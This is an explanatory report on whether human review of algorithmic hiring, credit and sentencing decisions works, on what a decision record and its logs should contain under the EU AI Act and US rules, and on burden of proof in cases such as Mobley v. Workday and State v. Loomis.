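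The regulator (the ICO) often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the ICO's report, describes a tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but focuses on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button to reject them.

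The ICO's *Key findings* give the example of a company with about 10,000 applications for 100 jobs. At five minutes each, one person would need 111 working days to read them all. Reviewers are therefore least likely to catch the mistake that harms candidates most. When the tool rates a strong candidate too low, nobody may ever read the application, whereas somebody will probably notice an overrated candidate at the interview.

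The employers volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, so the findings can't show how common the problem is across the economy. The ICO also didn't examine outcomes, so nobody knows how many good candidates lost out. The findings are still a reason to distrust what organisations report about themselves. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government study in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its output and 67% said they checked it significantly, but many of the recruiters would presumably have said the same.

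### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for people to oversee public-sector algorithms. He argues that they rest on the untested assumption that people can provide this oversight. Most research suggested that they can't. People tend to accept bad recommendations and reject good ones, so letting them override the system may add errors.

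Green argues that rules requiring human oversight are worse than useless because they make a flawed system look safe. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS risk scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is pointless if it is never allowed to change a sentence. If it is allowed to, the court was relying on judges to correct the score's errors, with little evidence that they could.

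Oversight rules also shift blame from the people who build and choose a system to the people who use it. Detroit police arrested a Black man after facial recognition software wrongly identified him. The software companies blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but they had not chosen to use such an unreliable system.

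The ICO's findings support Green's point about false security. The employers believed that a person was deciding, so they had not put in place the safeguards that UK law requires for automated decisions. But his claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too broad. In several of the experiments he cites, people had to predict outcomes such as reoffending from much the same facts as the algorithm. The child-welfare staff and the people checking debt cases had better information. The argument about blame doesn't depend on how good reviewers are, because even a perfect reviewer would not make it acceptable to use an algorithm for a purpose that violates people's rights.

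### Can better design help?

One reply to Green is that reviewers fail because their tools are poor. Explanations are the most popular remedy, but the results are mixed. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, in one case even though they had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. The Commission's experiment showed explanations on screen and still found no difference between the fair and the discriminatory AI. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which reviews this research, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easier than doing the task alone. For example, a loan officer can do little with a chart showing that "credit history" lowered the score by 40 points, but a link to the furniture debt listed as unpaid on the credit report would let the officer check whether the applicant has paid it.

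Warnings may help as well. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors worked with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained planted errors. Some also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each suggestion, based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The traffic light fails if all the models make the same mistake, and a colour code can also discourage checking, as it did with the recruiters who skipped the red candidates.

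Organisations should also make it easy for reviewers to disagree with the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. The loan officer faced the same problem, because approving a loan against the score required a manager's signature.

A second approach is to have reviewers make their own decision before they see the AI's. In experiments, this has reduced over-reliance on the AI. It also uses up most of the time the system was supposed to save, so it is more practical for difficult cases or a random sample than for every file.

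Organisations can also reserve review for cases where a reviewer has something to add, such as by reading a doctor's letter that the software can't. Many instead send reviewers the cases in which the model is uncertain, whether or not a reviewer can add anything. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) works through the possible outcomes for a loan and warns that this practice can hurt protected groups. If the model leans towards approval and a prejudiced lender overrides it, the applicant is worse off than with no review. Organisations that use this approach should check whether overrides favour some groups over others.

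Green wants institutions to take over the main responsibility. Before using an algorithm, a public agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence from experiments that staff can oversee it. The agency could not go ahead until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. This would put responsibility on the people who choose the system. The process would be slow, and a private bank is unlikely to ask the public for permission to use a credit model. But a bank can test its reviewers before relying on them.

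### How to measure a reviewer

Suppose a bank's system refuses 1,000 applicants and 50 of the refusals are wrong. Reviewers look at all of them and overturn ten.

| | Wrong refusals | Sound refusals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overturned | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Upheld | 42 | 948 | 990 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The reviewers caught 8 of the 50 errors, or 16%. They also reversed 2 of the 950 sound decisions, or 0.2%. After the review, 44 decisions were wrong (the 42 errors they missed and the 2 they added), down from 50.

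The bank can't work out either figure from the 1% override rate in its records. The rate would also be 1% if all ten overturned refusals had been wrong, leaving 40 errors, or if all ten had been sound, leaving 60. This is a problem for guidance that treats a low override rate as a sign of rubber-stamping. A bank can raise the rate by telling its officers to overturn more refusals, but that may only add mistakes.

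To fill in the table, the bank has to find out which refusals were wrong. It can give a random sample of them to experienced officers who see neither the score nor the first decision, and ask them to decide again using checked data and the bank's own policy. A small sample won't be enough, because among 100 of the 990 upheld refusals the officers would find about four errors on average, and might easily find one or eight by chance. The officers can also be wrong, and the bank will rarely learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan.

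### Testing with planted errors

A quicker method is to slip files with known errors into the reviewers' normal work, as the medical trials did. The bank might create 40 files in which the system has counted a debt twice or missed part of the income, and record how many the officers catch.

A small sample gives an imprecise estimate. If the officers catch 10 of 40 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 25%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 40%. The bank must also include sound refusals, because an officer who overturned everything would catch every planted error. The officers also need the document that reveals the error. If they never see payslips, a test with wrong incomes measures the bank's procedure rather than their attention.

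Tests with planted errors can easily make reviewers look better than they are. Obvious mistakes are easier to invent than subtle ones, and officers who know about the test will read more carefully until it is over. Planting errors too often can also inflate the results. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people searching simulated baggage scans miss far more objects when the objects are rare. The doctors in Pakistan faced errors in half of their cases. A loan officer who meets one error in 20 files may well do worse, so the bank should plant errors rarely and over several months. It should use invented applicants, or correct the file before a real person receives the decision.

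### When the system is better than the reviewer

Reviewers are often less accurate than the system they check. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), some of 50 doctors had access to a language model. Their median score was 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes a similar result from 2019, in which people predicted better with an algorithm's advice but still did significantly worse than the algorithm.

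Review can still be useful in such cases. Suppose the officers in the example would get 15% of the files wrong if they decided alone, compared with the system's 5%. They still removed six errors overall, because they stepped in only ten times and were right eight times. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, overturning a refusal is worthwhile whenever the officer is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong refusal does three times as much harm as a wrong approval, the threshold falls to 25%. The officer's overall accuracy matters less than whether they recognise the few files in which they have relevant information that the system lacks.

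This review may not be the best use of an officer's time. At three minutes a file, 1,000 refusals take 50 hours, or more than eight hours for each error removed. In the same 50 hours, an officer could spend half an hour on each of 100 contested refusals, and would need to remove only seven errors to do better. That should be possible if the people who were wrongly refused are the ones who complain. Green warns that many people lack the knowledge or the means to ask for a review, so the bank should also spend some of those hours on a random sample of uncontested refusals.

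## What must the record of a decision contain?

A loan officer who reopens a contested refusal can check only what the bank kept. If the bank stored a score of 580 but not the credit report behind it, nobody can tell whether an unpaid furniture debt used in the score came from the credit bureau or from a typing error at the bank.

### Logs, decision records and documentation

A system log is a list of events that the software records automatically, such as "10:42:07, model 3.1 returned 580". A decision record contains everything about one decision: the inputs, the system version, the output, the rule applied, and what people did and why. System documentation describes how the vendor built and tested the system, and contains nothing about individual applicants.

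A bank can have a complete log and thousands of pages of documentation and still be unable to defend one refusal. It could prove that the model returned a score of 580 and show how accurate the model was in tests, but it could not prove that the officer opened the applicant's payslip.

### What the AI Act requires

From 2 December 2027, listed high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Article 12*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, requires the logs to cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, to the vendor's monitoring of it after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. These purposes concern how the system works in general, so a log can serve them without explaining why a particular applicant was turned down.

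The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Vendors of credit or hiring software have no such list and must decide which events are relevant.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. activeMind.legal's *Article 19* sets the same minimum for vendors. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documents they hold under financial services law. Keeping logs for only six months is risky for a lender. If it refuses someone in January and deletes the log in July, it has no log to check when the applicant complains in September.

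Both duties apply only to logs under the organisation's control. If the vendor hosts the model, the vendor may hold the log of the model's output while the bank holds the log of the officer's clicks, and the Act doesn't require a common reference number to link them. The duty to keep logs also doesn't cover reasons an officer gives in an email, because the system didn't generate them. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that, for the same reason, logs of inputs, outputs and errors miss many serious failures, such as confusion about who was supposed to check a result.

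Companies may also be unable to find the logs they have. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

### Unfinished standards

Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 provides the technical basis, and the European standard prEN 18229-1 connects it to the AI Act. In June 2026, the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had just gone out for comment. By October, the only finished standard for high-risk systems covered vendors' quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service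 keeps up to date.

The European logging standard is due to be published on 30 May 2027, six months before the duties begin. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, following the standard will create a legal presumption of compliance only after the Commission has reviewed it and it has been listed in the EU's Official Journal.

An early draft of the international standard, CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, suggests that a log entry could contain a timestamp, the component or person that produced it, the type of event, the data itself and a severity level. A reviewer's override can be an entry. Vendors choose which events to log according to risk. According to the draft, developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running, so records of the first refusals may lack a field that somebody needs.

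The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct how a system was functioning, well enough for "a competent authority or provider" to verify that it conformed. The definition does not include the person affected by the decision, so a lender that follows both standards may satisfy its regulator and still have a poor record of a particular refusal.

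### Credit and employment records

US credit law is more specific about individual applications. According to the CFPB, Regulation B requires a lender to keep the application, any other recorded information used to evaluate it, the notice, the specific reasons for the decision, and any written complaint from the applicant that the lender broke the law.

Under the CFPB's official commentary, a lender that uses a computer system need not store a copy of a notice if it can promptly regenerate the information. If a computer decides solely on data entered from a written application, the lender may keep only that data. The lender could then lawfully have no record of the correct income if a clerk typed 1,200 instead of 2,200.

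| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation under the AI Act | 10 years after the system goes on the market |
| Logs under the AI Act | 6 months |
| Credit applications under Regulation B | 25 months after the notice (12 for most business credit) |
| Hiring records under US federal rules for private employers | 1 year |
| Hiring records in California, including data from automated systems | 4 years |
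| Compliance records under Colorado's act | 3 years |

Applicants have five years to sue over credit discrimination, according to the Federal Register's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011). A lender that deletes each file after 25 months could therefore face claims for almost three more years with no record of what it did. A lender must keep the file longer if it knows of an investigation or a lawsuit, and an employer must do the same once someone files a discrimination charge. Neither the federal credit rule nor the federal employment rule mentions model versions, prompts or settings.

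### One refusal, field by field

Suppose the bank uses a language model to read the applicant's payslip and credit report, and a formula to turn the figures into a score. A loan officer then reviews the proposed refusal. A useful record would have ten fields:

| Field | Example | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and their source | Income €2,200, August payslip; unpaid debt €900, credit report of 8 September | The applicant can't prove that the bank counted a debt they had paid |
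| Time | 9 September, 10:42 | The bank can't rebut a claim that it already had proof of payment |
| Model and prompt version | Model 3.1, prompt 14, formula 6 | The bank can't rebut a claim that a faulty update caused the refusal |
| Settings | Temperature 0 | An expert can't properly test whether the model would read the payslip differently on another run |
| Output | 580 | The applicant can't show that the officer misread the score |
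| Threshold or rule | Refuse below 600, policy of 1 May | The applicant can't show that the bank used an outdated threshold |
| Authority | Credit committee set the threshold; officer may override it for loans up to €10,000 | A claim that the officer had no real power is more likely to succeed |
| Reviewer's action and reasons | Opened both documents; confirmed the refusal because of the debt | The bank will struggle to show meaningful human involvement |
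| Notice | Full text, sent 9 September | A US lender can't prove that it gave specific reasons in time |
| Later corrections | 16 September: debt was paid, new score 620 | The applicant can't show that the bank knew about the mistake when it refused them again |

A field missing from the record can hurt whichever side has to prove the point. The bank should store the actual values instead of a link to "the applicant's credit report" or "current policy", because either may change before anyone follows the link.

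### Has anyone tested such a list?

Brandes proposes, as a general standard, that a decision record is sufficient if it is true and lets someone who has only the record and the documents it cites explain the result, see its limits, work it out again and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these uses and argues that a record that leaves any of them unanswered is inadequate for at least one use.

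Most of the questions match fields in the table. The other two are what the result does not establish and what must stay true for it to hold. For the loan, the record might state that the refusal is not a finding about the applicant's credit in general and that it depends on the credit report being correct.

To test how much software can check, Brandes wrote three artificial records and made 164 copies, each with one defect. A basic format check rejected the 51 copies that lacked a required section and accepted the other 113. It also accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer the questions were empty. Three additional checks caught the remaining defects, but this was inevitable because Brandes had designed both the checks and the defects.

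Brandes looked at 25 real statements from online platforms about why they had restricted a user's content or account. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. One platform had filled in the compulsory field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades, so someone else might have graded a few differently.

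The ten questions are a well-argued checklist, but nobody has tested whether people with a sufficient record challenge decisions more successfully than people with an ordinary one. The study does give a bank good reason not to rely on compulsory fields. An officer who has to enter a reason can type "see score" 150 times a day, and only someone who reads some of the entries will notice.

A good record can also show that a decision was wrong. In one of Brandes's artificial cases, a system had to flag any change made to a clinical trial after patients began to enrol, but it flagged one made before the trial's expected start. The record contained the rule, the date of the change and the expected start date, so a reader could find the mistake by applying the rule again.

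### Running the decision again

To replay a decision, someone loads the stored inputs into the same version of the system, with the same settings, and compares the new output with the recorded one. For the bank's points formula, a pocket calculator is enough. For a trained model, the bank also needs the model file, the code that prepares the data, and the same versions of the underlying software. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends giving each dataset and training run its own identifier so that a team can reconstruct how it made the model.

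A matching output confirms that the recorded inputs and version produce the recorded score, but the inputs may still be wrong. The formula will return 580 as long as the paid debt is in the data. Replaying the decision without the debt is more useful, because the new score of 620 shows that the debt lowered the score by 40 points. If the output doesn't match, the bank has to find out whether somebody altered the record, restored the wrong version, or used a model whose answers vary between runs. A replay can't repeat the officer's judgment, so the record should identify which part of the decision depended on it.

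A bank often can't replay a decision made with a model that a vendor hosts. The vendor may withdraw the version, change it under the same name, or add hidden instructions to the prompt. It may also release many new versions in the five years that a US credit applicant has to sue. The bank can ask the vendor to archive old versions, but it shouldn't count on getting them. It should at least save the exact request and the full response as evidence of what the model returned, even if nobody can reproduce it.

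### When an agent gathers its own evidence

An AI agent chooses its own next step and can call outside tools, such as a credit bureau's database or a web search. If the bank replays the agent's work a month later, the bureau may return a different report. The record must therefore include every call the agent made and every response it received.

During a replay, the bank can feed these saved responses to the agent. This works until the agent makes a different request, such as looking up the applicant's employer when it originally asked for bank statements. The bank has no saved response to that request, so the replay stops. Using live tools instead may have side effects, such as a second credit check or a second refusal letter.

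*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) argues that agents should produce their record as they work, because an audit trail pieced together from prompts and outputs doesn't contain the reasoning. In Seck's design, the agent works in separate steps, such as retrieving evidence, classifying the case and checking it against rules. The software saves the result of each step and decides whether a person must approve before anything happens.

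This makes it easier to find the step where a decision went wrong. But if a language model writes the reasoning for a step, the text may not describe how the model reached the result, even though the software saved it immediately. Seck tested the design on only 11 insurance appeals, and measured whether the decisions were right and whether mistakes went to a person. The test did not measure whether anyone could use the records in a dispute.

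### Making later changes visible

Seck's system protects its records with a hash chain. A hash is a short number that software calculates from data, and it almost always changes if the data change. Each entry stores a hash calculated from both its own content and the previous entry's hash, so an edit to one entry affects every hash after it.

Suppose the bank corrects the applicant's score to 620 but overlooks the new score and confirms the refusal in letter number 214. To illustrate the chain with a toy hash, we can add the number in the entry to three times the previous hash, divide the sum by 97 and keep the remainder as the new hash.

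| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Original score: 580 | 580 + 3 × 0 = 580 | 95 |
| 2. Corrected score: 620 | 620 + 3 × 95 = 905 | 32 |
| 3. Letter confirming the refusal: 214 | 214 + 3 × 32 = 310 | 19 |

An employee now tries to hide the mistake by changing 620 to 590. The second entry should then have the hash 2, but the stored hash is 32. If the employee replaces the 32 with a 2, the third entry should have the hash 26, but its stored hash is 19. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which gives numbers of up to 78 digits and makes it impractical to find different content with the same hash.

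The employee can still replace the 19 with 26, which makes the whole chain consistent again. An organisation that controls every entry can therefore rewrite its history. To prevent this, it has to regularly give the latest hash to an outsider, such as an auditor. An auditor who had noted the 19 would see that the chain no longer ends with it.

Even then, the chain proves only that nobody has changed the entries since the auditor received the hash. If the model returned 610 but the bank recorded 580 from the start, the chain preserves the false number. If the officer phoned a manager about the case and nobody recorded the call, the chain shows no gap. Brandes rewrote one of the artificial records so that a split vote appeared unanimous, and the false version passed every check. To catch such a falsehood, someone has to compare the record with one that the decision maker didn't write, such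 as the credit bureau's own copy of the report it sent.

### Reasons at the time and afterwards

The officer could write on 9 September that the refusal was due to the unpaid debt, or write it the following spring, when a lawyer asks. A reader can't distinguish the later account from a rationalisation, even if it is honest, and by then the officer knows which reason would help the bank. In US judicial review, the timing can decide the case, because the agency can't rely on grounds it didn't give when it made the decision. A private lender faces a similar problem if the officer's later account includes a principal reason that was missing from the notice.

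One of Brandes's checks flags any record written more than 24 hours after the decision. This check is sensible, but anyone who can edit a record may also be able to change its date. The bank should have officers enter their reasons before the notice goes out, and should add later explanations as separate, dated entries without overwriting the original reasons.

Reasons given promptly can also be useless if they are too general. "I considered all relevant factors" would fit any refusal, but a reviewer can check a statement such as "the credit report lists €900 owed to a furniture shop, and the applicant sent no proof of payment."

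### The cost of keeping records

The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than its purpose requires. A bank may keep what it needs to defend itself against legal claims, but this hardly justifies storing every payslip indefinitely. Large files of payslips and medical letters also attract thieves. The bank can reduce both problems by setting separate retention periods, for example deleting detailed technical logs after a year and keeping the ten fields until the time limit for claims has passed.

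If the bank deletes the payslip, it can keep the payslip's hash. An applicant who later produces the same file can prove that the bank once had it, but a new scan of the same page would have a different hash. The bank should also hash the personal data separately and put only that hash in the chain entry, so that it can delete the data without breaking the chain. It needs to attach a random number to short items such as scores before hashing them, or anyone could discover a score by hashing every possible value until one matched.

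Records of simple decisions need little storage. At 200 kilobytes each, 1,000 decisions a day take up about 73 gigabytes a year. If an agent saves 50 megabytes of web pages and documents for every case, the total rises to about 18 terabytes a year, all of which must be searchable. The draft international standard also warns that logging can slow a system down.

Many organisations will worry more that their records could help the other side in a dispute. If an officer writes "I would approve this, but no manager will sign", the applicant has strong evidence that the review was a formality. But if a bank tells its officers to write less for this reason, it can't show that they properly reviewed other cases.

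Staff may also change what they record. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues who adjusted the timing of records, classified events favourably or falsified entries. Still, most of those who said record-keeping had changed their organisation described the change as positive. In one account, someone changed the records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards. An auditor who already held the latest hash could have caught this.

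## Who must prove what when a decision is challenged?

A complete record is of little use to an applicant who can't see it, and many people start a challenge with nothing but a refusal letter. Their chances depend partly on the burden of proof, which determines who loses if the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. For example, if nobody can establish whether a bank's model counted a furniture debt twice, the side that had to prove its claim loses.

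### How the burden moves

The GDPR's accountability principle, in Article 5(2), requires a controller to follow the basic rules on personal data, such as accuracy and fairness, and to be able to show that it does. In a December 2023 judgment about tax data that hackers had stolen in Bulgaria, the Court of Justice held that the controller had to prove its security was adequate. By the same reasoning, a bank should have to show that it took reasonable steps to keep the data behind a score accurate. Someone who wants compensation must still prove that they suffered damage and that the breach caused it.

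Under EU equality law, the claimant first has to prove facts that suggest discrimination. The burden of proof then shifts to the employer or lender, which has to prove that it did not discriminate. In 1989 the Court of Justice took this approach to a Danish employer that paid men 6.85% more than women on average. Because nobody could follow its system of pay supplements, the employer had to show that sex was not the reason for the difference. An employer that can't explain its hiring model could end up in the same position.

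Rejected applicants rarely have such figures. A German company twice turned down Galina Meister, an engineer, without an interview, and she wanted to see the file of the person it hired. The Court of Justice held in 2012 that she had no right to see it, but that a national court could count the company's refusal to tell her anything as one of the facts suggesting discrimination. A company that says nothing about its software runs the same risk.

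In the United States, a claimant who alleges intentional discrimination in employment bears the burden of persuading the court throughout the case. The employer only has to offer a legitimate reason with some evidence for it, and the claimant must then prove that discrimination was the real reason. In a disparate-impact case, the employer has more to prove once the claimant has shown that a practice causes a disparity.

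| Challenge | The person affected must show | The decision maker must show |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR claim for compensation | Damage caused by a breach | That it followed the rules |
| Discrimination claim in the EU | Facts that suggest discrimination | That it did not discriminate |
| US impact claim about race or sex in employment | A practice that causes a disparity, and later any better alternative | That the practice is job-related and necessary |
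| US impact claim about age | A practice that causes a disparity | That it relied on a reasonable factor other than age |
| Judicial review | That the decision was unlawful | Its actual reasons and the material behind them |

In judicial review, the challenger usually has the burden of proof even though the public body has the evidence. English courts reduce this problem by requiring public bodies to explain candidly how they reached a decision, and may draw conclusions against a body that doesn't. US courts generally review the record that the agency compiled, so a gap in that record can lead a court to set the decision aside.

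### Mobley v. Workday: can a vendor count as an employer?

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through websites that ran on Workday's recruiting software and didn't get any of them. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

The federal laws Mobley relied on apply to employers, their agents and employment agencies, so they would cover Workday, a software vendor, only if it fit one of these categories. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself and did not plausibly allege that Workday recruited candidates for employers.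 But he had plausibly alleged that employers delegated part of their traditional role to Workday by letting its tools reject applicants or recommend advancing them. That would make Workday the employers' agent, and the judge saw no legal difference between an agent that uses software and one that uses staff.

She tested Workday's position with an imaginary vendor that secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers don't know, so they have not discriminated intentionally. If the law doesn't cover the vendor either, nobody is liable. But a company that sells spreadsheets doesn't become an agent when an employer uses one to sort applicants by date of birth and reject the older ones.

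At this stage Mobley only needed plausible allegations. He said that one application, sent at 12:55 a.m., was rejected at 1:50 a.m., and that a company had turned him down for a job much like the one he was already doing there as a contractor. The judge also gave weight to the number of rejections. The rejections justify an investigation but don't prove discrimination, because a long run of them can also happen by chance. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, reports the claimants' own figures, which show that employers using Workday received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance of success, independently of the others, about one person in 2,700 would fail 100 times in a row. If the chance were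 2% for the jobs Mobley wanted, 13% of applicants would.

Judge Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because knowing that a tool has unequal effects does not amount to intending them. She allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed.

### The nationwide age claim

In May 2025 the judge let Mobley invite other people to join the age claim as a "collective". People have to opt into a collective, whereas a class action for damages generally includes everyone who doesn't opt out. This collective is open to people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations".

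The same court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) defines that phrase in three parts. Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application. The result must have been something other than a recommendation to hire. Either the employer must have received that result or Workday must have rejected the applicant automatically. The definition excludes anyone the software screened using only criteria the employer chose, because Workday would then be in the same position as the seller of the spreadsheet.

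This line can be hard to apply. Workday's Candidate Skills Match tool compares an application with the job posting and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The employer writes the posting, Workday's AI extracts the skills and judges the match, and a recruiter may decide to read only the "strong" applications. The judge thought that someone with a "low" result could belong to the collective, but told the parties to work out what counts as a recommendation.

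Workday objected that applicants had different qualifications and that employers could switch the AI features off. Judge Lin replied that the main question, whether the AI system puts people over 40 at a disadvantage, was the same for everyone in the group. Members don't need to show that they would have got a job, because the alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms, though anyone who wants damages may have to prove more. Workday estimated that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in this period, but the judge did not accept the group's potential size as a reason not to notify people.

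Two rulings in 2026 widened the case. In March, HR Dive reports, Judge Lin confirmed that job applicants, as well as employees, can bring age claims based on disparate impact. In June she held that California's discrimination law can apply to Workday even when the applicant and the job are elsewhere, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) adds that she let a claim proceed that the software uses gaps in employment as a sign of disability.

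### Who has the applicant data?

To prove a disparity, the claimants need to know how the tools rated older and younger applicants. Workday hosts this information, but its customers' contracts generally forbid it to look at applicants' confidential data. The contracts make an exception for court orders, and in 2025 Judge Lin expected that Workday could probably use this exception to identify the people who should receive notice.

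A year later, the exception did not help the claimants get evidence. On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that a party must produce only what it controls, and Workday had no legal right to obtain the data from its customers on demand. Some of the subpoenaed employers had meanwhile told the claimants to ask Workday. Judge Beeler encouraged everyone to cooperate.

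She also let Workday withhold the results of its own bias tests. Attorney-client privilege protected them because Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the purpose was legal advice, and Workday had not given the data to a regulator. Workday could mention in a public fact sheet that it tests for bias without losing this protection. But a company that wants to use such results to prove its fairness will normally have to disclose them. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to put lawyers in charge of bias testing. An employer that follows this advice should also have some tests it is willing to show a court.

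The claimants did get Workday's reports to the government about its own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools to hire its staff. The standard report, the EEO-1, counts employees by sex and race or ethnicity but not by age, so it will be of little use for the age claim.

In September 2026 the claimants asked the court to certify classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed certification on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of those people. It also points out that the claimants' expert did not analyse age, because the data the claimants had obtained did not include it.

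Workday also points out that the claimants applied to 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and to nearly 500 that had not, and that they describe the same rejections and silence from both. This weakens the inference the judge drew in 2024 from Mobley's rejections. But it can't show that the features treat age groups equally, because an applicant can be turned down for different reasons at different employers. Only the ratings, matched with applicants' ages, would settle that question.

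Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has found that Workday's software discriminates, and the company denies that it does. If the claimants fail because they couldn't get the data, that will not show that the software is fair.

State legislators can bar some defences, but this doesn't give claimants the evidence they lack. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that a Connecticut law has barred employers since October from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. A rejected applicant there still has to show that discrimination took place.

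### Kistler v. Eightfold: is a hiring score a consumer report?

The plaintiffs in another lawsuit are trying to avoid the need for statistics. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI in California in January 2026. They allege that its software gathers information about job applicants and gives employers a score from 0 to 5 for how well each person suits the job. They argue that this makes each score a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, like a background check.

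If the claimants are right, employers must tell applicants about the report and get their written permission. Before rejecting an applicant because of it, employers must provide a copy and a chance to respond. The applicant can also dispute errors, which the company that made the report must investigate. To win, the claimants would have to prove that the Act covers the scores and that these steps did not happen, but they would not need to compare how the software treats different groups.

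The dispute will probably depend on whose information Eightfold evaluates, and for whom. The Act covers companies that assemble or evaluate information about people to supply reports to others. Eightfold has said that it uses only what candidates share and what its customers provide, which would make it look more like a tool that employers apply to their own files. In 2024, the CFPB issued guidance that supported a broad reading of the Act for hiring scores, but it withdrew that guidance in May 2025. If the claimants win, applicants would have something to check, although a score can be free of factual errors and still be a poor guide to who can do the job.

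### Secret scores in Houston and Wisconsin

When a public body relies on a vendor's secret formula, the person affected may be unable to meet their burden of proof. Two US courts dealt with this problem differently.

Houston's school district rated teachers with software from the company SAS that compared pupils' test results with predictions. The district could end teachers' contracts over low scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court found that neither the teachers nor the district could recalculate a score, because SAS kept the formulas and code secret. The district also would not promptly correct a mistake, since rerunning the analysis for one teacher could change everyone else's score.

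The court let the teachers go to trial on their claim that this denied them due process, but it did not order SAS to reveal its secrets. It reasoned that if a public employer can't let people check an algorithm, the remedy is to stop using it for such serious decisions. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted similar secrecy. The vendor of the COMPAS risk score would not reveal how it weighted the answers about Eric Loomis. The court held that he could check the answers, which came from public records and his own interview, and that this was enough. It also required warnings to judges, including that the weights are secret and that some studies suggest the tool overrates the risk of minority offenders.

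Under the *Loomis* approach, the applicant refused by the bank would see the income, missed payments and debt, but not the points for each. They could find the wrongly recorded debt, but not an error in adding up the points. The warnings caution the judge but don't help the defendant identify a specific error.

The cases do not directly conflict. The Houston district could dismiss someone because of a score, whereas the judge who sentenced Loomis would have imposed the same sentence without one. The Houston ruling also only allowed a claim to go to trial. Still, a public body that relies heavily on a score no one can check should expect a court to follow Houston.

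### The presumption that computers work

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. From the mid-1980s, prosecutors who relied on computer records had to prove that the computer was reliable. Parliament repealed this requirement in 1999 because it had become a burden in routine cases. Since then, a defendant has had to point to some sign of a fault before the prosecution must prove that there was none.

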